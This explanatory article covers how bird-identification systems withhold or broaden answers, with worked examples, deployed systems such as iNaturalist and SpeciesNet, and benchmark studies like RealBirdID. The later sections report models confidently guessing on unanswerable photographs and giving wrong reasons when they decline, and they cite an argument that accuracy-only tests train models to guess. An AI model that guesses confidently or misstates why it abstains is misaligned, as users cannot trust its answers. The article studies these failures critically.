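A system that withholds a species name can still answer "a woodpecker", list the most likely species, or send the photograph to someone who knows birds better.

### Adding up the probabilities within a group

Biologists sort species into genera, genera into families, and families into orders. When no single species reaches the threshold, taxonomic roll-up adds up the probabilities of the listed species in each genus, then in each family, and so on, and returns the name of the first group whose total reaches the threshold.

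In an invented example, an app lists eight birds, four of them woodpeckers, and has a threshold of 0.65. For one photograph, the classifier gives Downy Woodpecker 0.40, Hairy Woodpecker 0.35, Red-bellied Woodpecker 0.15 and Northern Flicker 0.05. The other four birds share the remaining 0.05.

| Name | Listed species it covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Downy Woodpecker | 1 | 0.40 |
| *Dryobates* (Downy and Hairy) | 2 | 0.75 |
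| Woodpecker family | 4 | 0.95 |
| Bird | 8 | 1.00 |

Neither Downy Woodpecker nor Hairy Woodpecker reaches the threshold on its own, but their genus reaches 0.75, so the app gives the genus. If the threshold were 0.8, the genus would also fall short, and the app would give the broader answer "a woodpecker".

A broader name can be right even if the bird's species isn't on the classifier's list. If a classifier splits its probability for a Gray Kingbird photo between Couch's Kingbird and Tropical Kingbird, both species are wrong, but "kingbird" is correct. Rolling up to a broader name doesn't help with a photo of a squirrel, because every listed species is a bird, so the total probability for "bird" is always 1.

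Roll-up also works badly when lookalikes belong to different families. Northern Mockingbirds and Loggerhead Shrikes are both grey birds with white patches in their dark wings, but the smallest group in the example that contains both is the order of perching birds, which includes more than half of all bird species. If the classifier gives each of them a score of 0.48, roll-up replaces a choice between two species with "a perching bird".

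### As precise as the accuracy target allows

Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets* (2012), treated the choice of name as an optimisation problem. Their system gives the most precise names it can while keeping a chosen share of its answers correct. A name counts as correct if it is the true class or any group that contains it. Answering "bird" every time would therefore always be correct, so the system also needs a reward for precision:

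information in bits = log₂(species on the list) − log₂(species the name covers)

In the woodpecker example, a species name is worth 3 bits, the genus 2, the family 1 and "bird" 0. A wrong name is worth nothing. The system gives the name with the highest value of

(information + λ) × probability of the name

where λ is a bonus for being right, however vague the name.

| Name | Information | Value at λ = 0 | Value at λ = 5 | Value at λ = 30 |
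|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downy Woodpecker | 3 bits | 1.20 | 3.20 | 13.20 |
| *Dryobates* | 2 bits | 1.50 | 5.25 | 24.00 |
| Woodpecker family | 1 bit | 0.95 | 5.70 | 29.45 |
| Bird | 0 bits | 0.00 | 5.00 | 30.00 |

The answer moves from genus to family to "bird" as λ rises. The developer searches for the λ at which accuracy on the validation set matches the target. Deng and colleagues prove that, under conditions that normally hold, this λ gives the most information possible at that accuracy.

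Their rule can give a different answer from a simple threshold. Suppose Downy Woodpecker has a probability of 0.66 and its genus 0.95. A threshold of 0.65 accepts the species name. With λ at 5, the species scores 5.28 and the genus 6.65, so the rule returns the genus, which carries one bit less information but lowers the chance of error from 0.34 to 0.05. Deng and colleagues compared their method with one that returns the most specific name above a threshold, and theirs gave more correct information at the same accuracy.

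On 1,000 ImageNet classes, an ordinary classifier of the time got 41.5% of the pictures right. With a 90% accuracy target, the new method gave an exact class for 28% of the pictures, a broader group for 55%, and "entity", which covers everything, for the other 17%. Today's classifiers would name the exact class far more often, but the principle is the same. The researchers also removed five classes, including German Shepherds, from the training set, and the method often gave a correct broader name for pictures of those classes.

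### What deployed systems do

iNaturalist already used broader names in 2017. Its co-director, Scott Loarie, gave figures from a test on 50,000 photographs in a reply to *Identification Tool Suggestions* (2017), a thread in the site's discussion group. The first suggestion was the right species 57% of the time, and the right species was among the top ten 78% of the time. Above these suggestions, the site recommended a broader group when it could. It did so for 77% of the photographs, and the group was right in 93% of those cases.

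Across all the photographs, the recommendation was therefore right for about 72%, wrong for 5% and absent for 23%, while the first suggestion was wrong for 43%. These figures don't measure how informative the recommendation was, since "insects" and a genus of two species both count as right.

In the forum thread *Computer Vision should tell us how sure it is of its suggestions*, the site correctly identified a photographed ant as a carpenter ant, with the label "pretty sure". But its first species suggestion, with a score of 64.3, was wrong, and the right species came second with 7.0.

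iNaturalist says its system looks for a common ancestor among the model's top results, then adds species that people have recorded nearby. The model can also score some groups directly. According to iNaturalist's *Vision Model Updates*, the developers of the 2019 version pooled photographs of rarely photographed species into their genus or family until there were enough to train on.

Wildlife Insights, a platform for camera-trap images, used to show "No CV Results" (CV stands for computer vision) whenever confidence was below 65% for a species or 95% for an empty image. In December 2020, it announced that it would instead show the next higher taxonomic group whose summed confidence exceeded 65% (Wildlife Insights, 2020). This reduced the number of "No CV Results" by up to 40%.

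The stricter threshold for empty images makes sense because people may never look at those images again. Under Chow's rule, a 95% threshold is appropriate when a mistake is 20 times as bad as withholding an answer, and a 65% threshold when it is about three times as bad.

The model behind Wildlife Insights is now available separately as Google's *SpeciesNet*. It combines a detector that finds animals, people and vehicles with a classifier that names species, groups and empty images. In simplified form, the system works through these rules:

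1. If the detector is highly confident that it has found a person or vehicle, give that label.
2. If the classifier's score for "blank" is above 0.99, label the image blank, whatever the detector found. A somewhat lower score is enough if the detector found little or no sign of an animal.
3. If the top species doesn't occur in the country where the camera was, move up to a group that does.
4. If the species score is too low, move up to the first group with a good enough total.
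5. If no group qualifies but the detector found an animal, answer "animal".
6. Otherwise, answer "unknown".

In *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet*, Sharma and Zhao (2026) ran SpeciesNet on 13 images from Queensland, taken from records of feral pigs and cats. These are five of the results.

| Classifier's first choice | Score | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
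| Wild boar | 0.656 | Wild boar |
| Wild boar | 0.622 | Pig family |
| Domestic dog | 0.438 | Mammal |
| Wild boar | 0.404 | Even-toed hoofed mammals |
| Large-antlered muntjac | 0.206 | Even-toed hoofed mammals |

The first two rows fit a species threshold of 0.65. In the last row, the classifier's first choice was a deer from Southeast Asia. If the animal was a pig, the final answer was still right, because pigs and deer belong to the same order.

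Birch and Morris (2026), in *Where wild things roam*, report that SpeciesNet names a species 83% of the time on camera-trap projects kept out of training, and that 94.5% of those names are right. If only species names count as answers, coverage is 83% and selective risk is 5.5%. They don't report how often the broader names were right.

Merlin Photo ID, as described earlier, gives a short list of possible species, which avoids the problem with mockingbirds and shrikes.

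### Filtering by place

A location filter removes species that don't occur where someone took the photograph. Wildlife Insights added a filter by country in 2020 and reported that it removed at least 15% of the model's errors on average.

Removing a species can raise the confidence in the remaining ones, as it did for Couch's Kingbird in photograph B. When a location filter removes Tropical Kingbird, the rise is correct if that species never occurs at the location. SpeciesNet more cautiously returns a broader group when its first choice fails the filter.

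It is hard to know where a species never occurs. In *AI bad fail*, an early discussion, an iNaturalist contributor explained that the site wasn't yet removing species by location because its observations were an incomplete record of species' ranges. Users in the thread about confidence scores complained of the opposite problem, that a single misidentified observation could make a species count as "seen nearby" and so encourage more mistakes. Sharma and Zhao warn that a filter can also suppress the correct name of an escaped or introduced animal.

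iNaturalist now weights its suggestions by the modelled chance that a species occurs at the location, as iNaturalist explains in its introduction to this "Geomodel". A low weight makes a stray bird less likely to appear at the top, but a clear photograph can still outweigh it. The site also uses the model to find records worth checking. In iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations*, the example is the Joro Spider, an Asian species spreading through the southeastern United States. The model ranks a sighting in Oklahoma as the most unusual, and people can then examine it.

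For a bird app, weighting and checking seem better than a strict filter, because birders care most about birds that turn up in unexpected places.

### Birds labelled "blank" and "animal"

A cautious system can give an animal a broad name even when it has enough information for a more precise one. Markoff and Galaktionovs (2025), in *Hierarchical Re-Classification*, examined 15,031 detections in African savanna images. SpeciesNet had labelled 2,862 of them "animal", 891 "blank" and 288 "mammal", together 27% of the total.

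Many detections that the classifier labeled "blank" or "animal" were birds, and its scores contained evidence of this. The researchers changed the label to "bird" if at least three of the classifier's top five labels were bird species and their scores added up to at least 0.3. This rule recovered 761 birds, about a fifth of all the "blank" and "animal" detections, and was right 96.8% of the time.

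The recovered label was only "bird", so the species still had to be identified. For another 456 detections, the researchers compared each picture with confidently named ones from the same collection and gave a more precise name. They judged 96.5% of these names correct, and 296 of them were species names. For detections that SpeciesNet had called blank, they judged only 79.4% of the names correct.

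Markoff and Galaktionovs are the technology chief and chief executive of Animal Detect, which sells the platform that uses this method, and they checked the results themselves. In their process, people also review the detector's boxes before classification, so the bird rule might label more empty frames as birds on unreviewed images. The study gives a good reason to look at what a cautious system discards, but its results need an independent test on other collections.

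Discarding pictures below a confidence threshold can also distort research. It may remove whole survey sites, and it can bias the results if low confidence is related to what the researchers want to measure (Cohen, Schliep and colleagues, 2026, *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*).

Cohen and colleagues studied the body condition of deer using an AI's full set of confidences for 104,464 images, rather than only the confident scores. They put these into a statistical model together with 92 human ratings, which help the model estimate how far to trust the AI's ratings. A researcher counting birds could likewise use all the species probabilities, even for photographs where the app wouldn't name a species.

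### A list with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of species chosen to contain the true one at a stated rate, such as 90%. Papers call this rate coverage, but it is different from the share of inputs that a system answers.

The method needs a validation set. Suppose it has 999 photographs.

1. For each photograph, subtract the probability of the true species from 1. The result is high when the classifier did badly.
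2. Sort the 999 results from lowest to highest and take the 900th as the cutoff. In general, for n photographs and a target rate of 1 − α, take number (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new photograph, include every species for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cutoff.

If the 900th result is 0.88, the set includes every species with a probability of at least 0.12. Here are the sets for the three invented kingbird photographs.

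| Photograph | Probabilities | Set |
|---|---|---|
| A: sharp Western Kingbird | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | Western |
| B: Couch's or Tropical | 0.48, 0.39, 0.07, 0.06 | Couch's, Tropical |
| C: blurred bird | 0.48, 0.18, 0.17, 0.17 | All four |

Photographs B and C have the same top-choice confidence, but their sets lead to different replies. B's set contains two species from the same genus, so the app can name both. C's set includes every species on the list, so the app should ask for another photograph. With a longer list of species, a set that spans several families would be an even stronger sign that the picture shows too little.

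If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 999, its result is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This guarantee holds even if the probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor classifier will need longer sets to reach the same rate.

However, the 90% is an average over all photographs. If 95% of the birds are Western Kingbirds and 5% are Couch's, the sets could contain the right species for 92% of the Westerns and only 52% of the Couch's. A developer can calculate a separate cutoff for each species, but a 90% rate requires at least nine photographs of each. With fewer photographs of a species, only the full list of species is certain to meet the target.

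The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the short sets. Suppose 700 of 1,000 photographs get a set with one species, and the true species is missing from 100 of the 1,000 sets. If all 100 misses are among the 700, about 14% of the single names are wrong. An app that presents a one-species set as its answer should therefore measure the selective risk of those answers.

A prediction set can't include Gray Kingbird if the classifier wasn't trained on that species. A photograph of one may produce a long set, but it may also produce a single wrong name, so conformal prediction doesn't replace a check for unfamiliar subjects.

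Roll-up can be seen as a restricted version of the same idea. Deng and colleagues note that their method belongs with those that let a classifier answer with any set of classes, except that theirs allows only sets that form a named group. A named group is easier to read than a list of 12 species, but a list is better when the candidates are two lookalikes from different families.

### Handing the photograph to a person

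A system can also pass low-confidence photographs to a person, which researchers call deferral. This saves a lot of work if the system handles the easy photographs well, but the person then gets only hard ones.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied deferral when classifying camera-trap images from the Serengeti by whether they contained an animal. Their system deferred to a person when the AI's score fell between two cutoffs, which they chose so that about 1% of images were deferred. They estimated that this would reduce the human work from about 302 hours a month to at most 3.

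They then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred images, half of which the AI had got wrong. A message above each image gave the AI's guess, the fact that the AI had deferred, both or neither. The last two figures in the table follow from the averages the researchers report.

| Message | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
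| The AI deferred, and its guess | About 59% |
| The AI's guess | About 56.5% |

Telling people only that the AI had deferred gave the best result. Bondi and colleagues think people may have examined the image more closely because they took this message as a sign that it was difficult, but they didn't measure how long people spent on each image.

Wrong guesses from the AI lowered people's accuracy more than correct guesses raised it. Compared with no message, showing the guess alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI had got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had got wrong. People tended to agree with the AI's correct answers even without seeing them, so there were fewer answers for a correct guess to change. They also followed the guess more often when they were unsure themselves.

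The size of the effect may not carry over to birds. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other collections, uses or levels of expertise. Two experts who took the same test also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but the details differed. People who must choose among hundreds of species may benefit more from a list of candidates than people answering a yes-or-no question would.

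People's low accuracy on the deferred images in this test matters as much as the differences between messages. They did only a little better than guessing and had most trouble with the same images as the AI. On ordinary Serengeti images, individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time. Sending a photograph to a person is therefore useful only if that person can see something the classifier misses or has knowledge it lacks, such as what an unlisted species looks like.

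A second opinion is also less useful if the person giving it has already seen the first. In the 2017 discussion, an iNaturalist user complained that people were posting the app's suggestions as their own identifications, and asked the site to mark which ones came from the computer. A bird app could ask reviewers for their own answer before it shows them the classifier's.

### A percentage, a phrase or a reason

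For years, iNaturalist showed phrases instead of numerical scores. In *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a contributor to the site's development explained that the scores were mainly for ordering suggestions, and that people would be too tempted to read them as confidence and rely on a "black box" over their own judgement. In the thread about confidence scores, one of the people who train the model added that nobody should interpret the scores as statistical probabilities, because the site has many more photographs of some species than of others.

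Users in that thread disagreed about whether to show the scores. Those in favour argued that without visible scores, the first choice on a list of bad choices looks the same as the first choice on a list of good ones. Others expected beginners to trust a high number even when the right species wasn't on the list. The site later showed percentages in its iPhone app but not on its website (*Iphone app AI percentages*, 2025), and Bora, in *Feature parity request* (2026), asked for them on Android too.

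Phrases can also mislead. One user reported that the site had used the words "pretty sure" to suggest a genus when the insect belonged to a different order. Another, in *How to get photo-based suggestions on web page?*, saw the message "We are not confident enough to make a recommendation" and thought the feature had gone missing.

A reason such as "the tail is hidden" can show the photographer what to do next, unlike a percentage or a phrase such as "pretty sure". But the system has to get the reason right, and it is still difficult to distinguish a blurred photograph from one of an unlisted species.

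Bondi and colleagues didn't compare percentages, phrases and reasons, so their experiment can't show which is best. A sensible reply for photograph B would be "Couch's or Tropical Kingbird: this photo doesn't show enough to tell which". The developer could add a percentage if they have checked its calibration on similar photographs. If none of the system's checks points to a clear cause, "not sure" is more honest than a guess at the reason.

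## How well current models withhold an answer on bird photographs

A multimodal language model can name the bird in a photograph, decline to name it, or explain what the picture doesn't show. RealBirdID, which Lawrence and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, tests all three. The models did badly, although some of the test's design choices make it hard to say how badly.

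### Photographs that birders left unnamed

Lawrence and colleagues took their photographs from iNaturalist, where volunteers often explain in the comments why they can't identify a bird. The researchers began with 1.4 million bird observations and kept the first photograph of each. They used a detector to remove pictures without a bird and the quality score MANIQA to remove the worst of the rest, which left 410,000. They also dropped dead birds, eggs and feathers, and any observation with fewer than two contributors.

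A program then searched the comments for reasons nobody could name the species. It found about 5,300 photographs that the volunteers had identified to genus at best. An expert checked some of these with a field guide and threw out the doubtful ones, and the researchers used the corrections to improve the search. The final collection has 3,253 unanswerable photographs, labelled by reason: the bird's call is needed, the angle or an obstacle hides the important marks, or the image quality is too low.

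For comparison, the researchers collected photographs of every species in the same genera, up to 200 per species. They used only observations that iNaturalist rates as "Research Grade", which usually means that at least two thirds of the volunteers agreed on the species. This gave 31,885 answerable photographs of 3,442 species.

The labels come from birders discussing real pictures, so the test is more realistic than one made by blurring clear photographs with a computer. But an automatic quality filter ran first, so the photographs labelled "low quality" had passed it and still left birders unsure. The test therefore provides little evidence of how models handle worse photographs, such as one where a kingbird is only a yellowish smudge at dusk. Some of the answerable photographs may also be harder than they seem, since the model gets one picture, while volunteers can use the place, the date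 or other pictures of the same bird.

### Confidence no better than guessing

Lawrence and colleagues tested six multimodal language models and ten models that compare a picture with written names. They converted each model's output into probabilities over all the species and used the highest probability as the confidence score. They then varied the threshold and compared the share of unanswerable photographs on which the model would withhold an answer with the same share for answerable ones. The area under the curve formed by these two shares, called the AUROC, measures how well the score separates the two sets.

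A second measure, based on Deng and colleagues' method, gives higher scores to names that are both right and precise. The table shows both measures for six of the models.

| Model | Species named correctly | Naming score | AUROC, answerable against unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | 17.0% | 68.9 | 49.6% |
| SigLIP | 3.7% | 53.7 | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 56.4 | 46.2% |
| GPT-5 | 10.4% | 57.7 | 44.1% |
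| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.7% | 54.2 | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 3.1% | 46.3 | 39.2% |

(The study is inconsistent about the 57.7. The main text gives it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a chart in the supplement by Lawrence and colleagues gives it to GPT-5. The main text also puts Gemini's AUROC 3.4 points behind BioCLIP's, which fits only the chart's version, so the table follows the chart.)

Across all 16 models, the AUROC ranged from 39% to 53%; guessing would score 50%. A threshold strict enough to withhold answers for most of the unanswerable photographs would also withhold them for a similar or larger share of the answerable ones.

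Gemma 3's AUROC of 39% means that, oddly, it was usually more confident about the photographs that nobody could identify than about the answerable ones. The mix of birds may explain this, since a model could easily be more confident about a crow that can't be identified to species than about a clear photograph of a rare warbler. Only 61 genera supply 85% of the unanswerable photographs, with crows and large gulls the two most common groups, while the answerable photographs cover thousands of species from around the world, many of them obscure. GPT-5 named the right genus for 58.6% of the unanswerable photographs and 45.6% of the answerable ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 60.1% and 52.8%.

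The AUROC therefore depends partly on how familiar the birds are and partly on whether the photograph shows enough to answer. Comparing answerable and unanswerable photographs within each genus would be a fairer test, and the models might do better on it.

GPT-5 could have given a correct genus for more than half of the unanswerable photographs, so an assistant that withholds everything would often leave out a correct genus it could have given.

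Confidence did help separate right names from wrong ones. GPT-5 named 10.4% of the answerable photographs correctly, but its accuracy averaged over every level of withholding was 21.5%. The two figures would have been about the same if confidence had been unrelated to being right. So a threshold can remove wrong names for these models, but it does not help find the photographs that no expert could name.

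Using a different score made little difference. The supplement compares top-choice confidence, entropy and the margin, and all three performed close to guessing, with the margin slightly ahead.

Models that were better at naming birds did not do better at withholding either. Lawrence and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between the two abilities among the ten picture-and-name models, and call it not significant. Their published scores for those models give a correlation of about −0.2, so the 0.60 may be a misprint. With only ten models, neither figure is good evidence of a link. A newer model, BioCLIP 2, named 41% of the species correctly, but the researchers left it out of the main comparison because its training data included 56.5% of the answerable photographs.

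### Location data that helped only with names

Birders often use location to identify birds, so Lawrence and colleagues repeated the test with a short list of likely species for each photograph, drawn from a model of where species live. The average naming score rose from 57.2 to 88.1, but the average AUROC for finding unanswerable photographs rose only from 45.8% to 47.7%.

That rise was small because all ten picture-and-name models improved, from an average of about 47% to 53%, but all six multimodal language models got worse, from about 43% to 38%.

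The gain in naming is also larger than an app could expect, because the lists revealed much of the answer. They had between 1 and 34 species, nearly always from the correct genus alone, whereas a real location might have a few hundred bird species from dozens of genera. A list with only one species also gives that species a probability of 1, however blurred the bird is.

### Permission to refuse

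Users see an assistant's reply but not its probabilities, so Lawrence and colleagues also checked whether models declined to name a species in their replies. They wrote instructions with three levels of encouragement to abstain, worded each level 15 ways, and gave the instructions to several open models with the unanswerable photographs.

The models seldom declined to answer a plain question about the species, and how often they declined varied a lot with the wording. Across 15 versions of the plain question, InternVL3's rate typically ranged from 3% to 23%. This range is one standard deviation on either side of the average, so some versions probably fell outside it.

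Telling Qwen2.5-VL to refuse if it was unsure raised its average refusal rate from 15% to 67%. The standard deviation across versions also rose, from 7 points to 14. Telling the model that the photograph might be unanswerable didn't have the same effect. Gemma 3's refusal rate stayed at 1% to 2% under every instruction.

The rise to 67% covers only the unanswerable photographs. If Qwen2.5-VL also declined to name 67% of the answerable ones, the instruction made it more cautious but no better at choosing which photographs to refuse. However, the model names only 6.7% of the answerable photographs correctly, so refusing most of those would be sensible too. To judge such an instruction, a developer would need to measure the refusal rate on both sets and the share of correct names among those the model still gives.

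### Blaming the picture

When the models did decline, they often gave the wrong reason. When Qwen2.5-VL declined, it cited image quality in every case where quality was the labelled problem, but also in 42% of cases where the real problem was the angle or an obstacle. Almost no model ever replied that the bird's call was needed.

The four models compared also declined to answer at similar rates whatever the problem was. One declined on 28% of the photographs with quality problems, 29% of those with a hidden view and 28% of those that needed the bird's call for identification. The largest difference was in another model, which declined on 16% of the poor-quality photographs and 10% of those that needed a call.

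A model can detect blur without any information about birds, but to report that it needs the bird's call, it must have learned that the candidate species look the same. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the training data is also biased towards visual explanations. A photographer who submits a perfectly focused picture of a silent Couch's Kingbird may therefore get a request for a sharper one, which wouldn't help. The reason for withholding an answer can also be uncertain, since experts may disagree about what counts as an obstructed view.

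### Easier subjects

Wang and Nalisnick found in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) that permission to refuse worked much better on everyday subjects. They asked six models to sort 3,000 photographs into ten broad classes, such as bird, cat and truck, and to answer "unknown" for anything else. The models answered "unknown" for between 72% and 99% of the 1,200 photographs that showed something else, and at least 96% of their "unknown" answers were right.

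GPT-4o mini caught 97% of the outside pictures and wrongly rejected about 2.4% of the rest. If outside pictures made up only 2% of uploads, as in the earlier example of false alarms, about 45% of its "unknown" answers would be right.

In a second test, the models classified 1,000 photographs damaged by noise, blur or similar effects. With a plain instruction, accuracy fell as the damage increased. When the instruction allowed "unknown" for ambiguous pictures, the models rejected more of the badly damaged ones, and accuracy on the pictures they didn't reject was nearly perfect in several settings.

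The results were much worse on specialist pictures. One set had 1,000 heart traces and 500 meaningless line drawings. GPT-4o mini rejected all the drawings but also nearly 900 of the real traces, so only 36% of its rejections were correct. Llama 3.2 rejected only 31% of the drawings.

The models also classified 5,000 galaxy images into four shapes. Volunteers had already classified the same galaxies, and their disagreement showed which images were ambiguous. Accuracy fell sharply on the ambiguous images, and letting the models answer "unknown" barely helped. Wang and Nalisnick think the models didn't know enough about galaxies to recognise the ambiguous ones.

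Kingbirds are probably more like the galaxies than the cats and trucks. An assistant that is allowed to answer "unknown" can probably recognise that a squirrel isn't a bird, but it needs the same specialist knowledge to withhold a name for a silent Couch's Kingbird as it would to identify one.

### Newer models and more reasoning

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have newer successors, but there seem to be no published RealBirdID results for those models. Lawrence and colleagues also ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at their lowest reasoning settings. GPT-5 wrote almost no reasoning before its answer, and Gemini averaged 87 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning.

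More reasoning might have helped. In another of Wang and Nalisnick's tests, Qwen 2 detected 22% of the pictures outside the ten classes when told to give only its answer, and 92% when it had to describe the picture first. GPT-4o mini detected 97% either way. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the model, and nobody has shown it for birds.

There is also evidence that reasoning doesn't solve the problem. "AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions" (2025) tests models on about 35,000 text questions from 20 collections, including questions that have no answer, leave out necessary details or rely on outdated facts. Lawrence and colleagues cite its finding that larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists its results for 23 models. None of the questions includes a picture, so the results don't show how models handle a bird photograph with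 a missing detail, such as a wing bar.

Newer models may recognise more species. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* reports on WorldVQA, a test of naming exactly what a picture shows, including bird species, products and landmarks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28%. These scores combine many subjects and don't measure how well models withhold answers. On RealBirdID, being better at naming birds didn't make models better at abstaining.

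The most direct recent evidence on withholding comes from *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which built a test of 2,079 examples by altering questions about images and documents in 22 ways. Under ordinary instructions, three leading models answered nearly all the unanswerable questions. Systems in which several models check each other's work withheld answers more often, but they were less accurate on answerable questions.

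On the document questions, the systems recognised 86% of the cases where the evidence had been removed, but only 38% of those where the question contradicted the evidence. A bird photograph with the tail hidden is closer to missing evidence, which is mildly encouraging. However, a missing tail mark is harder to notice than a missing page, because the reader has to know which marks matter.

### Stated confidence

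A developer who can't see a model's probabilities can ask the model for a numerical confidence, then apply a threshold to that number. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and a separate program accepted or rejected the answer.

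| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

The threshold works, but only in large steps, because the model mostly gave round confidence scores such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 changes almost nothing, while raising it to 0.92 removes most of the remaining answers. A developer can't get 40% coverage from this score alone.

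The study then cut the number of video frames from about 18 to 6. Median confidence stayed at 0.9, and the paper concludes that the model's confidence doesn't reflect missing evidence. That seems too harsh, because a video can lose two thirds of its frames and still show the answer, and confidence should fall about as much as accuracy does. Accuracy without a threshold fell by only about 4 points, and mean confidence fell by about 3. At a threshold of 0.71, the system answered 53.7% of questions instead of 63.7%, and its selective risk was still about 9%.

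The study's other score, the probability the model gives its answer, is more worrying. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it has to answer with a single letter from A to E, the probabilities of those letters work like a classifier's softmax output. With all the frames, the mean top probability was 0.87 and accuracy was 82%. When the model saw only the first half of each video, accuracy fell to 77% but the mean top probability was still 0.86. A bird app could use the same method by lettering its candidate species, if the provider reveals the token probabilities. Its developers would need to check calibration on poor photographs separately.

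### Repeated answers

The developer can instead ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the replies, and use the share that give the most common answer as the confidence score. Suppose an assistant sees photograph B ten times and answers "Couch's Kingbird" six times and "Tropical Kingbird" four times. The score is 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.8 the assistant withholds the species. All ten answers name birds in the same genus, so it can still reply "a kingbird".

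Ten repeats give only a rough estimate of how often the model would give the same answer. If it would answer "Couch's" 70% of the time in the long run, it has a 38% chance of doing so at least eight times out of ten. Ten repeats also cost ten times as much as a single answer. The developer still needs a validation set, because an agreement of 0.8 doesn't mean the answer has an 80% chance of being right.

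Wang and Nalisnick used a version of this that doesn't need a list of species. They had a model describe each picture 20 times, converted each description to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were:

caption diversity = 1 − average similarity between pairs of descriptions

If the average similarity is 0.9, the diversity is 0.1. Diversity increased with the amount of damage to the everyday photographs, and it was higher for the pictures that the models later rejected. For the galaxies, diversity stayed flat however much the volunteers disagreed. Repeated classifications of the galaxies didn't reveal the ambiguity either.

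*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples that show when comparing repeated answers helps to detect errors. Asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Comparing the answers would have exposed the guesses. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, so it gave the same wrong answer at least five times. A bird model that has learned to call every plain-tailed kingbird "Tropical" would give the same answer even more often.

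The threshold can also apply before a model finishes a long answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stops a text model partway through its reasoning if its estimated chance of success falls too low.

### An explicit target

The developer can also put the threshold in the instruction, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests of language models. The instruction sets the threshold t, and the model gains 1 point for a right answer, gets 0 for "I don't know", and loses t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

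| Target | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

For a confidence target of 0.75, UNU's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* says the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because it loses 3 points for a mistake.

The penalty makes guessing worthwhile only above the target. If p is the chance that the answer is right and the target is 0.8, the expected score for answering is

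p − 4 × (1 − p) = 5p − 4

Giving a name has a higher expected score than the 0 points for "I don't know" only when p, the probability that the name is correct, is above 0.8. This scoring is equivalent to Chow's rule, because subtracting 1 from every score gives the penalties used for the kingbirds, 1 for withholding and 5 for a wrong name.

A model may not follow the target it is given, as the birthday example shows. A developer can check by running the same validation photographs with targets of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. If the model follows the instruction, coverage and selective risk should both fall as the target rises, and each answer should have at least the stated chance of being right. If it names the same birds at all three targets, the number has no effect, and the developer should instead apply a separate threshold to the model's stated confidence or repeated answers.

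### What developers ask for and what tests reward

AI developers publish guidelines in which they ask their models to be honest about uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec has ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks them to express calibrated uncertainty and admit when they don't know something.

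A ranking like OpenAI's doesn't set a threshold, because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong name is than no answer. A bird app's developer still has to choose the penalties for a wrong name and for no answer, and put them in the instruction or in the program around the model.

Kalai and colleagues argue that training encourages models to guess rather than withhold an answer, because most tests count only right answers. Suppose two assistants each see 100 bird photographs and can reliably identify 60. The first declines to name the other 40. The second guesses on those 40 and gets 10 right, so it scores 70 while the first scores 60.

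| Scoring | Declines when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per right answer | 60 | 70 |
| Same, with 4 points off per wrong answer | 60 | −50 |

The second assistant is better by the usual scoring, so developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala makes a similar point about the later stages of training, which penalise "I don't know" as heavily as a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat the case against accuracy-based tests in their *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They want the main tests to be scored differently, since a few extra tests for made-up answers can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

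The first stage of training also contributes. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to imitate text will make some false statements even if the text has no errors. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. A kingbird's appearance follows a pattern, so this minimum doesn't directly apply to naming birds. It may matter more for facts like which pairs of species can be told apart only by their calls.

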